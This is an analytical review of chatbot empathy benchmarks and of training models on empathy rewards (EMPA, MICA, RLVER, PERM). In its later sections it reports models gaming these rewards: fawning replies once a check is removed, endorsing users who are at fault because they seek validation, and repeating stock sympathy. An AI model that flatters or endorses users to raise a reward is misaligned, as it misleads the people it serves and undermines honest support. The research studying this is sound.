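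A judge might plausibly give these marks to three replies to the student. The 18-word reply from the first section, which recognises that telling her mother sounds harder than the exam, gets (1, 3, 0) because it shows understanding and identifies a feeling she had not named. A clever reframing, such as "The exam tests how you revise, not whether you'd be a good nurse", gets (3, 0, 0). The 55-word reply that begins "Oh no, I'm so incredibly sorry, my heart is breaking for you!" gets (−2, −2, −2), the penalties for performative empathy.

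| Reply | Marks | Strength ‖*v*‖ | cos θ | Effective work Δ*E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises her dread | (1, 3, 0) | 3.16 | 1.00 | 3.15 |
| Reframes the exam | (3, 0, 0) | 3.00 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Performative sympathy | (−2, −2, −2) | 3.46 | −0.78 | −2.70 |

The first reply scores over three times as high as the reframing, although their strengths are similar. A score based on strength alone would rank the performative reply first, because that reply has the greatest strength and strength ignores the minus signs. Ignoring the minus signs matters for one of EMPA's tests.

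After scoring each reply, EMPA adds its marks to the need vector and scores the next reply against the result. The first reply would leave the student at (−6, −18, −2). A chatbot can therefore lose points for overdoing something useful. Suppose the chatbot instead gave the student two highly motivating replies, each marked (0, 0, 3). The first would score 0.27 and turn her small proactive need of −2 into a surplus of 1. The second would score −0.14 because she would no longer need motivating.

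### Whether the formula prevents verbosity bias

Zhang and colleagues argue that scaling the ideal direction to a length of 1 stops a chatbot from gaining credit by writing more or sounding more emotional. But this step only removes the size of the user's need from the calculation, while the size of the reply's marks still counts in full. If the judge mistook the long sympathetic reply to the student for deep emotional understanding and marked it (0, 3, 0), the reply would earn 2.83 instead of −2.70. Whether EMPA has a verbosity bias therefore depends mostly on the judge, as it does with simpler scores.

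The scoring key limits how much length can raise a score. No reply can earn more than 3 points for any kind of empathy, so validating the same feeling five times doesn't help. But a chatbot can still score higher by covering all three kinds. For the student, a reply marked (3, 3, 3) would earn 4.05, compared with 2.83 for one marked (0, 3, 0). Until a need is fully met, any positive mark adds to the score, even if the user hardly cares about that kind of empathy. Covering all three kinds usually takes more words, and the formula doesn't penalize length.

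### Success, passive listening and the final score

EMPA counts a conversation as a success if it meets two conditions. The chatbot's total effective work must exceed a threshold. The chatbot must also either bring the user's remaining need close to zero or, if the user is very hard to help, keep its replies well aligned with that need.

Zhang and colleagues included the work threshold partly so that what they call "low-effort passive listening" would not count as success. In practice, the marks already prevent this. A reply of "mm" expresses no new understanding and affirms nothing, so it would probably get (0, 0, 0) and leave the need unchanged. The need vector is a running total of the judge's marks, so it cannot shrink just because the user feels better after talking. Because of the formula's geometry, reducing the need by any amount also takes at least that much effective work. A chatbot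 that brings the need close to zero has therefore done nearly enough work to cover the whole initial need, so the threshold matters mainly for the second route to success.

This is a drawback if brief replies sometimes help, as counsellors believe. "Mm" might lead the student to mention that her mother borrowed the money, and the next reply could then show deeper understanding. EMPA would credit only that next reply. It would still count the benefit, unlike a rubric that scores every reply in isolation, but the "mm" would lower the average work per reply. A judge might also treat a series of such replies as repeated stock phrases, which lose 5 points each.

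The final score, EPM-Q, combines nine measures. Three concern the outcome and make up 40% of the score: how much the need shrank, the total effective work and the total marks. Three concern efficiency (20%): two versions of the effective work per reply, and how directly the user's state moved towards zero. Three concern stability (40%): the share of replies that did effective work, how well replies matched the need on average, and how rarely the judge gave penalties. EMPA adjusts the measures of total work and marks for the size of the initial need, so easy cases give no advantage. The final score can exceed 100.

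The table shows some of the results. The two totals are relative to the user's initial need, and work per reply is relative to a maximum the researchers calculated. Developers have since replaced the leading models.

| Chatbot | Total effective work | Total marks | Work per reply | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 117.6 | 122.0 | 139.0 | 107.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 100.3 | 113.9 | 111.4 | 99.8 |
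| GPT-5.2 Pro | 95.5 | 113.4 | 102.5 | 97.6 |
| Seed 2.0 | 87.2 | 134.2 | 55.7 | 87.6 |
| GPT-4o | 14.3 | 61.4 | 5.7 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 14.3 |

Seed 2.0 had the highest total marks of any chatbot tested, but it did about half as much effective work per reply as Gemini 3. Zhang and colleagues say that it kept validating the user's feelings without moving the conversation on. EMPA can detect this pattern, but someone who rated the replies one at a time might have found nothing wrong with them. A slow conversation is not necessarily a bad one, though, and because the users were simulated, the test could not show whether a real person would have preferred a faster one.

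Total marks, which make up about 13% of the final score, are also a weak point. They count every mark equally, whether or not the user needed that kind of empathy.

### Changing the persona but keeping the reply

To test whether EMPA scores depend on the user's needs, Zhang and colleagues took 251 replies and changed the user's persona while keeping the conversation and reply the same. They reversed some of the persona's priorities and added preferences to match, such as a dislike of analysis and jargon. A rater who looked only at the wording should give the same score for both personas.

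The same replies averaged 2.61 in effective work for the original persona and about 1.39 for a persona with different priorities, a fall of 1.22. Effective work fell in 72.5% of pairs, so EMPA is sensitive to the persona. But the median fall was only 0.17, so a minority of large falls produced most of the average, and EMPA is usually less sensitive than the average suggests.

The choice of replies also made a fall in scores more likely, because every reply had a positive score under the original persona. Some of those scores were probably positive partly by luck, in which case judging the same replies again would lower the average even if the persona stayed the same. A fairer test would include replies that suited the original persona badly and change the persona to fit them. If EMPA tracks need, the scores of those replies should rise.

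Much of the change may also come from the arithmetic rather than the judge. If the student's cognitive and affective needs swapped places, her need vector would be (−21, −7, −2). The score for the reply marked (1, 3, 0) would then fall by 1.26, from 3.15 to 1.89, even if the judge's marks stayed the same. A score meant to depend on need should change in this way, but the result mainly shows that the formula uses the needs the researchers enter. It does not show that a person with those needs would have found the reply less helpful.

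### Substituting performative replies

In the second test, Zhang and colleagues replaced 98 replies with performative ones, which offered emotional platitudes, motivational slogans, or interpretations of the user's problem in heavy psychological jargon. Effective work fell by 4.36 on average and fell in 81.6% of pairs.

The table compares EMPA with two simpler scores. The rubric-only score keeps the judge's marks but adds them with fixed weights, without using the direction of the user's need. The paper describes the other simpler score in two different ways.

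| | Persona changed: average change | Fell | Tied | Performative reply: average change | Fell | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EMPA | −1.22 | 72.5% | 3.2% | −4.36 | 81.6% | 3.1% |
| Rubric only | −0.09 | 46.2% | 44.2% | −0.36 | 85.9% | 5.1% |
| Direct LLM judge, or strength alone | −0.25 | 29.1% | 52.2% | +1.65 | 25.5% | 4.1% |

The last row is not good evidence that LLM judges reward performative empathy, because the paper describes the row's figures inconsistently. The table attributes them to an LLM judge working without a rubric. If that is right, the judge scored performative replies 1.65 points higher than the originals, which would be striking evidence of bias. But the text gives the same figures for a score that uses only the strength of the reply, ‖*v*‖. Strength treats −5 and +5 alike, so three severe penalties, (−4, −5, −5), have a strength of 8.1, far above that of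 any good reply. If the text is right, the rise could mean that the judge disliked the performative replies.

The comparison with the rubric-only score is clearer. That score fell for a slightly higher percentage of the performative replies than the full EMPA score did, so the judge did not need the formula to recognise them. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the full score fell much further, by 4.36 points instead of 0.36. But the two scores may use different scales, and multiplying every score by ten would make the fall ten times as large without changing the percentage of replies whose score fell.

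The formula helped more when the persona changed. The rubric-only score stayed almost the same in 44% of those pairs, while the full score did so in only 3%. The formula therefore mainly makes the score depend on who the user is, while the rubric detects empty sympathy.

The judge is instructed to penalise performative language, so it is not surprising that the rubric catches it. The researchers also refined the judge's instructions by trying them on real chatbot replies. The test shows that an LLM judge can usually follow such an instruction, which is useful for anyone designing a judge, although about 15 of the 98 performative replies still scored higher than the originals. The test is weaker evidence that EMPA can tell real support from imitation, because the researchers decided in advance which replies were bad and did not ask users.

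A judge with these instructions might also penalise sincere warmth. The test could not show whether this happens, because it had no highly emotional replies that were also right for the user. It did not control for length either. The substitutes differed from the originals in content as well as tone, and the paper does not report the length of either. Padded copies of good replies, like Soumik's, would test verbosity bias better.

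### How generous and consistent the judge is

In EMPA, Zhang and colleagues tell the judge that negative marks are the norm, but the leaderboard suggests that the judge gave the best chatbots much higher marks. Claude 4.6 Opus could score 139 for work per reply because Zhang and colleagues set 100 at a strength of 3.46, which assumes that marks go no higher than 2. The scoring key allows marks up to 3, so the real maximum strength is about 5.2. By the paper's definitions, Claude averaged about 4.8.

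To average 4.8, a chatbot needs close to full marks for all three kinds of empathy in almost every reply. The rubric reserves those marks for changing how someone sees their problem, finding a feeling they did not express and removing a psychological barrier. People seldom change that much from one message to the next, so it seems more likely that the judge was generous, or that simulated users are unusually easy to influence, than that Claude did all this nearly every time.

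A conversation in *MICA* raises similar doubts. A small model trained with EMPA responds to a simulated user who is delighted to have finally learned to parallel park. The judge gave 11 of the model's 12 replies the same marks, (1, 1, 1). When all three marks are equal, every reply points in the same direction, so EMPA can't distinguish emotional support from understanding or encouragement.

The replies are also repetitive. Three of them praise the user for finding her "own rhythm", and two call something better than "any external success". The rubric deducts 5 points for repeating stock phrases without adapting them, but the judge cannot have applied this penalty to affective empathy, because the total would then have been negative even with full progress marks. Repeated phrases like these are the kind of template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found, and scoring whole conversations was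 supposed to catch them.

However, the conversation gives slight evidence against verbosity bias. The first reply is 14 words and the last is more than 90, yet both got (1, 1, 1). A judge that strongly favoured length would probably have scored the last reply higher, though one conversation cannot settle the question.

Other LLM judges give broadly similar marks. *MICA* had three more models rescore the same replies and compared their marks with Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The cosine similarity was between 0.78 and 0.86, where 1 means the marks point in the same direction. However, judges who give mostly positive marks will get a fairly high similarity even if they disagree about what a reply does. For example, marks of (1, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 1) have a similarity of 0.87, although only the second judge found a hidden feeling. The models also differed in how generous they were, so a chatbot's score depends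 on which judge a developer uses.

### Simulated users and thirty scenarios

Simulated users may be easier to support than real people. Heo, Jin and Jo (2026), in *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*, argue that most simulators are too cooperative and too talkative. They trained their own simulator on 11,066 conversations from Reddit support groups and could set how much the simulated person resisted advice, how much they disclosed and how long their messages were. When they tested seven support chatbots with it, they found drops in performance that had not shown up with other simulators.

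Zhang and colleagues partly anticipated this problem by giving half of EMPA's simulated users a high "empathy threshold", which means that they reject generic comfort. But users can be difficult in other ways. The user in the parking conversation writes long, reflective messages and warmly agrees with nearly everything the chatbot says, whereas a real user may send six words and then go quiet. A chatbot that does well with talkative users may write far too much for that person.

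More direct evidence that simulated users can mislead comes from shopping tasks rather than emotional support. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in four countries. Tests with simulated customers overestimated how well AI agents did on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated how well they did on hard ones.

The leaderboard also uses only 30 scenarios, chosen from more than 1,000 to cover different needs and areas of life. If a chatbot's score in one scenario dropped from 100 to 0, its average would fall by 3.3 points, more than the 2.2-point gap between Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, so the order of closely ranked chatbots is uncertain. The gap between GPT-4o and the leading models is far too large to explain this way.

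Some of the reported figures conflict. The text describes 14 chatbots, but the leaderboard lists 16. The text also calls 86.7% of the scenarios hard or extreme, while the appendix puts only 16 of the 30 (53%) in those categories. More seriously, Qwen 3 32B scores 14.8 on the leaderboard, but *MICA* reports 68.9 for the same model before any extra training. The papers do not explain this 54-point gap. A change in settings could be responsible, but a gap this large makes it risky to compare EMPA scores from different studies.

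### Why the human ratings did not settle the matter

Zhang and colleagues ran a small pilot to see whether EMPA's scores matched people's reactions. They asked annotators to study a persona card and rate each reply as if they were that person. The annotators disagreed substantially with one another, although the paper gives no figures.

Zhang and colleagues think the annotators could not convincingly imagine lives very unlike their own, such as those of an elite climber or someone with a rare disease. The annotators' values and moods also affected their ratings. The researchers therefore did not treat these ratings as the correct answers and relied instead on the two tests with altered personas and replies.

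Their explanation is reasonable, and low agreement does not prove that EMPA is wrong. But if people cannot reliably tell how a climber with a particular history would feel about a reply, an LLM judge may not be able to either. Its ratings may be more consistent than people's without being more accurate.

Researchers could also have users describe their own needs instead of playing a role, talk to a chatbot and rate how well each reply met those needs. They could then calculate Δ*E* from the stated needs and test whether it predicted the users' ratings better than the rubric marks alone or the reply's word count did.

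## Training chatbots on empathy scores

A judge that slightly favours long replies does little harm if developers only use it to compare finished chatbots that differ widely. The bias matters more when developers use the score as a reward, because reinforcement learning changes the chatbot in whatever way raises the score.

This happens in GRPO, a common training algorithm. The model writes several replies to the same message, and a judge scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and makes replies with positive results more likely. In an invented example, three replies show equal understanding, but each is 15 words longer than the last and scores 0.1 points higher, about the rate Jisun measured. The scores of 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 become −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Scores of 3, 5 and 7 would become the same numbers,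 so training pushes the model towards the longest reply as strongly as if it were four points better than the shortest.

When replies are about equally good, raters' bias toward longer or more emotional ones determines what the model learns, and repeated training reinforces it. Real differences in understanding can outweigh the bias, and developers often limit its effect by penalising a model for moving too far from its starting point. Several research groups have tried to avoid the problem by rewarding replies for meeting the user's need.

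### A simulated user's mood as the reward

*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025) introduces SAGE, which scores a chatbot by its effect on a simulated user. An LLM plays a person with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each chatbot reply, the LLM works out how the person would react, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 and writes the person's next message. The paper uses SAGE to compare 18 models.

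*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used this score to train a chatbot. The chatbot talks to the simulated user for up to ten turns, and its reward is the final emotion score divided by 100. A long or gushing reply raises the reward only if it improves the simulated user's mood.

Training raised a small Qwen2.5 model's score on SAGE's benchmark from 13.3 to 79.2, close to GPT-4o's 79.9. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. But DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so the chatbot may have learned what raises DeepSeek-V3's scores rather than what helps people. The researchers call the reward "verifiable" because the simulated user gives reasons for each change of mood. The reasons make the score easier to inspect, but they don't show that a real person would feel the same way.

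The reward also didn't prevent stock sympathy. The best result came from a model that had to write out its thinking before each reply. Models trained without this step tended to settle on generic lines such as "I'm here for you", but still scored 61.7 and 68.3.

### Understanding, expression and reception

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, give separate scores for three parts of empathy. The model first writes a private analysis of the user's situation and then a reply. An LLM judge scores the analysis for understanding and the reply for expression. It also scores reception, meaning how well the reply would meet the user's unspoken need from the user's point of view. The reward is based on the harmonic mean of the three scores:

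$$\text{empathy reward} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{understanding}} + \frac{1}{\text{expression}} + \frac{1}{\text{reception}}}$$

The scores in the table are invented.

| | Understanding | Expression | Reception | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor understanding, strong expression | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| More balanced reply | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

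The first reply would score higher on an ordinary average, because its full marks for expression and reception make up for its poor understanding. The second scores higher on the harmonic mean because a low score reduces that mean sharply. The first reply can get a higher reward only by showing better understanding. Raising that score to 0.50 would lift the reward from 0.50 to 0.75.

This protection is incomplete because the judge scores understanding from an analysis that the user never sees. A model could correctly write in that analysis that the nursing student dreads telling her mother, and still send her the 55 words of performative sympathy. The problem would have to show up in the expression and reception scores.

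Those two scores also reward emotional effect. PERM is designed to encourage "expressive richness", and the top mark for expression requires evocative language that could come from a great novel. Full marks for reception require a reply that moves the user and makes them eager to keep talking. In the table's second row, raising expression to 1.00 would increase the reward from 0.64 to 0.69 with no improvement in understanding.

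PERM therefore adds a bystander, an LLM judge that ignores empathy and deducts up to 0.5 for replies that are unclear, unhelpful or padded. When the researchers weakened or removed the bystander, the model began to write fawning replies, which is direct evidence that training on an empathy score can teach a model to flatter. Removing the bystander raised warmth from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20 on EQ-Bench 3, an emotional intelligence benchmark scored by an LLM, but lowered the overall score from 66.6 to 64.9.

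A further penalty subtracts 0.001 for each token beyond 768 (roughly 600 words). This prevents extremely long replies, but a model can still write far more than the user wants. In one published example, a mother writes 12 words about how peaceful the house is while her baby sleeps. The untrained model replies in 63 words. The PERM model uses 156 and suggests that she light a candle, read a book or listen to music. The longer reply also recognises that the moment might be "bittersweet", which the researchers count as deeper understanding.

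PERM raised the small Qwen2.5 model's overall score on EQ-Bench 3 from 60.1 to 66.6. The released RLVER model scored only 61.8, despite its very large gain on SAGE's benchmark. In a study with 68 people, raters preferred PERM's replies to the untrained model's for empathy in 62.5% of comparisons on everyday messages and 68.8% on EQ-Bench 3 scenarios, with margins of error of about ten points. They preferred PERM's replies to those of a model trained with a general-purpose reward in 50.0% and 66.7% of comparisons, respectively. The paper does not report average reply lengths, so it is unclear whether these third-party raters favoured longer replies.

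Shi and colleagues repeated the PERM recipe, including the length penalty, on the same Qwen2.5 model but with a different LLM as the training judge. The average empathy score GPT-4o gave to answers to mental health questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, even though the test prompt discouraged emotional language. But accuracy on a trivia test fell from 35% to 29%, and a score for honesty under pressure fell from 0.26 to 0.20. Most other abilities changed little.

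This was a single training run, and the losses are small in absolute terms. The honesty test has 125 questions, so the drop is about eight answers. The trivia test requires an exact match, so a correct answer can be marked wrong if it includes extra words. The bystander rated accuracy without reference answers, which may be why its ratings did not prevent the losses.

### Progress over a whole conversation

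PERM trains on single replies. In *MICA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues reward progress across a whole conversation, using EMPA's running total of what the user still needs. The reward for each reply is the amount by which it reduces that need. If the nursing student's need starts at 22.2 and a reply lowers it to 19.1, the reward is 3.1. The rewards add up to the initial need minus the need remaining at the end, so a chatbot cannot increase its total reward by prolonging the conversation.

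Training also credits a reply for later progress, discounted by 5% per turn, which EMPA's own scoring does not do. If a reply of "mm" led the student to mention that her mother had borrowed the money, and the next reply earned 3.1, the "mm" would get 2.9 in credit for it. A padded reply that happened to come before a good one would get the same credit, so the method depends on comparing several attempts at the same conversation.

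MICA raised the small Qwen2.5 model's EMPA score from 15.7 to 58.2. Since the reward came from EMPA's own scoring method, this mainly shows that the model learned what EMPA measures. Gains on other tests were much smaller, from 54.5 to 55.8 on EQ-Bench and from 51.5% to 54.2% on EmoBench. Training with each of three judges produced final EMPA scores between 56.8 and 59.5, so the gain does not depend on one particular judge, though all three could share a bias.

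### A rubric that changes with the user's need

Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, change the rubric at every turn. A language model reads the conversation so far, writes specific criteria for the next reply, and sets weights for understanding, emotional support and motivation that add up to 1.

Suppose a sympathetic reply to the nursing student scores 0.9 for emotional support and 0.3 for each of the other two. If emotional support has a weight of 0.6 for her first message and the others have 0.2 each, the reply's total score is 0.66. Once she asks how to begin the conversation, the weight of 0.6 might move to motivation, and the same reply would score only 0.42.

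The rubric writer learned partly from 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared. On 166 new pairs, the reply people preferred scored higher under its rubrics in 59.4% of cases, the other reply scored higher in 29.1%, and the rest were ties. If the people who compared the training pairs liked longer replies, the rubric writer could have learned to write rubrics that reward whatever longer replies tend to contain.

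Huang and colleagues compared the methods in the table using the same small Qwen2.5 model. They replaced the original reward in RLVER's training setup with the changing rubric, and they reproduced the MICA model themselves.

| Training reward | SAGE, DeepSeek judge | EQ-Bench 3, DeepSeek judge | EMPA, DeepSeek judge | EMPA, GPT-5.5 judge | Chosen as best by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 42.5 | 15.4 | 23.0 | not included |
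| PERM | 9.6 | 49.1 | 17.2 | 17.3 | not included |
| RLVER | 46.5 | 44.2 | 26.1 | 19.2 | 24.6% |
| MICA | 79.0 | 51.5 | 52.1 | 25.4 | 23.9% |
| Changing rubric | 91.4 | 55.9 | 95.8 | 38.4 | 51.5% |

The changing rubric came first with every judge, but its EMPA score ranged from 95.8 to 38.4 depending on the judge. The last column comes from 15 annotators with psychology-related backgrounds, who chose the best of three replies without knowing which model had written each one. Their choices are better evidence for the method than the EMPA scores. They chose MICA and RLVER about equally often, although MICA scored much higher with the DeepSeek judge. (Choosing only the best reply does not show how they would have ranked the other two.)

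When the researchers kept the changing criteria but made the weights equal, the SAGE score dropped from 91.4 to 64.2. When they kept the changing weights but used six fixed criteria, it dropped to 41.6. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from asking for something specific at each turn.

*From Measurement to Expertise* (Shayegani, Suh and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts a chatbot's empathy to the task. In the SENSE-7 conversations, people wanted more empathy for distressing and personal problems than for learning a skill. The researchers trained separate model add-ons for different groups of tasks and report that the gap between desired and perceived empathy shrank by 72.66%. They measured the gap with their own metrics and reward models, so the result is weak evidence that users would notice the difference.

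### Users who want to hear that they did nothing wrong

A reward based on a user's reactions assumes that pleasing the user also meets their need. Suppose the nursing student has told her mother she passed and wants to hear that the lie was fine. Hearing it might cheer her up tonight but leave her worse off when her mother learns the truth. A chatbot could validate her fear of being found out without endorsing the lie, but a reward based on her mood would favour endorsing it. For other people, what they want to hear is also what they need, as when someone blames themselves for something that was not their fault.

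About a quarter of RLVER's simulated users (24.6%) secretly want to be told they are blameless. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) varied this share from 0 to 50% without changing the rest of the training. The model could not see what each user wanted. The researchers then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had found half of the posters at fault.

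Two LLM judges counted a reply as an endorsement if it told the poster they were not in the wrong and did not mention any fault on their part. A warm reply that pointed out a fault did not count. Two people labelled 150 of the replies, and where both gave the same label, the judges matched it at least 96% of the time.

Before this training, Qwen2.5 endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters. After training without any validation-seekers, it endorsed 34% to 36%. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised the endorsement rate by 3.1 or 4.4 percentage points, depending on the judge.

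Asking for honesty hardly reduced the effect of training. In the five main tests, one of which used a Llama model, at-fault posters asked the chatbot to tell them directly if they were wrong. The trained models still endorsed them 6 to 25 percentage points more often than the untrained models did. Across six Qwen runs, the average increase was 11 points with a request for honesty and 13 without one.

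The trained models had not lost the ability to tell who was at fault. Zhang, Xie and colleagues showed this with two measures from signal detection theory, which separates how well a judge distinguishes two groups from how readily it says yes:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

Here *H* is the share of blameless posters the model endorses, *F* is the share of at-fault posters it endorses, and *z* converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve. The untrained model endorsed 61% of blameless posters and 34% of at-fault ones, which gives a *d′* of 0.69 and a *c* of 0.07. If training raised these figures to 74% and 48%, *d′* would still be 0.69, but *c* would fall to −0.30. The model would separate the two groups as well as before while endorsing both more readily. In the experiments, *c* likewise fell as the share of validation-seekers rose, while *d′* stayed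 level or rose slightly.

The researchers also replaced the emotion score with an LLM's rating of the whole conversation. The rating model was not told what the user wanted, and its instructions did not mention agreement. Raising the share of validation-seeking users from zero to 50% still increased endorsement by 13 points, compared with 17 under the emotion reward. The rating model could see the users' reactions, so it probably inferred from them that the users wanted validation.

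Telling the model each user's goal during training did not solve the problem either. The model then endorsed at least 96% of users who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter with most others.

Scores on standard benchmarks showed little sign of this change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed it. The validation measure in ELEPHANT, a benchmark for sycophancy, changed by between −0.084 and +0.018, because it counts most warm replies as validating even when they point out the poster's fault. On another sycophancy test, the trained Qwen models stayed within about 0.04 of the untrained one. EQ-Bench 3 scores ranged from 48 to 58, compared with 50.3 before training, and did not track the share of validation-seekers.

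The evidence from models that other researchers had already released is weaker. Zhang, Xie and colleagues predicted that two of these models would be more likely than their base models to endorse at-fault posters who asked for honesty. The endorsement rate rose by 3 or 6 points for an RLVER model, depending on the judge. The other model, MINT-4B, showed no increase with one judge and an increase of less than 3 points with the other, so the prediction failed. Five of the six usable models showed an increase with both judges, including one that rose from 30% to 64%. But these models differ from their base models in training data, reward and algorithm, so the mix of users may not be the cause.

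The controlled experiments give stronger evidence about the cause, but they mostly used one small model and one family of simulated users. Results also varied between runs with identical settings. Two runs that used RLVER's usual mix produced increases of 6 and 13 points. Nobody has tested whether training on real users' reactions would have the same effect.

### Whether warmth makes models less reliable

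Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) argue in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* that warmth itself causes errors. They rewrote the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content, then trained five models on the rewritten replies. The error rate on factual and medical questions rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

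Length does not explain the result. The warm models wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and their error rates were still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for this. The shorter replies do complicate the study's check that the models had become warmer, because SocioT Warmth, the automated score it used, tends to favour terse text. The researchers also trained two of the models on cold versions of the same conversations. These models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the originals'.

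Shi and colleagues object that the loss of accuracy may have occurred because the training conversations were so unlike the test questions. They trained three small models on similar conversations, along with control versions trained on the original, unaltered replies. The control models often lost at least as much accuracy as the warm ones. One version of Llama lost 14 points on a maths test after training on the unaltered replies but gained 2 after training on warm ones. On a test of common misconceptions, it lost 9 points after either kind of training.

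Neither control is conclusive. Cold replies are not neutral because a terse style may suit factual questions, which could have masked some of the damage the training conversations did to the cold models. Shi's control is neutral, but only one of the three models in that study, a small Llama, was also in Ibrahim's, and Shi's dataset was about ten times as large. Shi's study therefore cannot show how much of Ibrahim's result had the same cause.

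Prompting a model to be warm avoids the problem, because it involves no training. Ibrahim and colleagues did this with two models and found smaller and less consistent losses. Shi and colleagues used the same kind of prompt with GPT-4o-mini, and its accuracy fell from 91.5% to 84.6% in maths and from 73.2% to 62.0% on trivia, although the exact-match rule may exaggerate the trivia loss. With this prompt, Llama's maths score rose from 39.0% to 64.6%, but its medical reasoning score halved. Instructions to be warm can therefore reduce accuracy without any change in training data, but the effect depends on the model and the task. A prompt that reserved warmth for emotional messages kept GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at 90.4% in maths and 74.6% on trivia.
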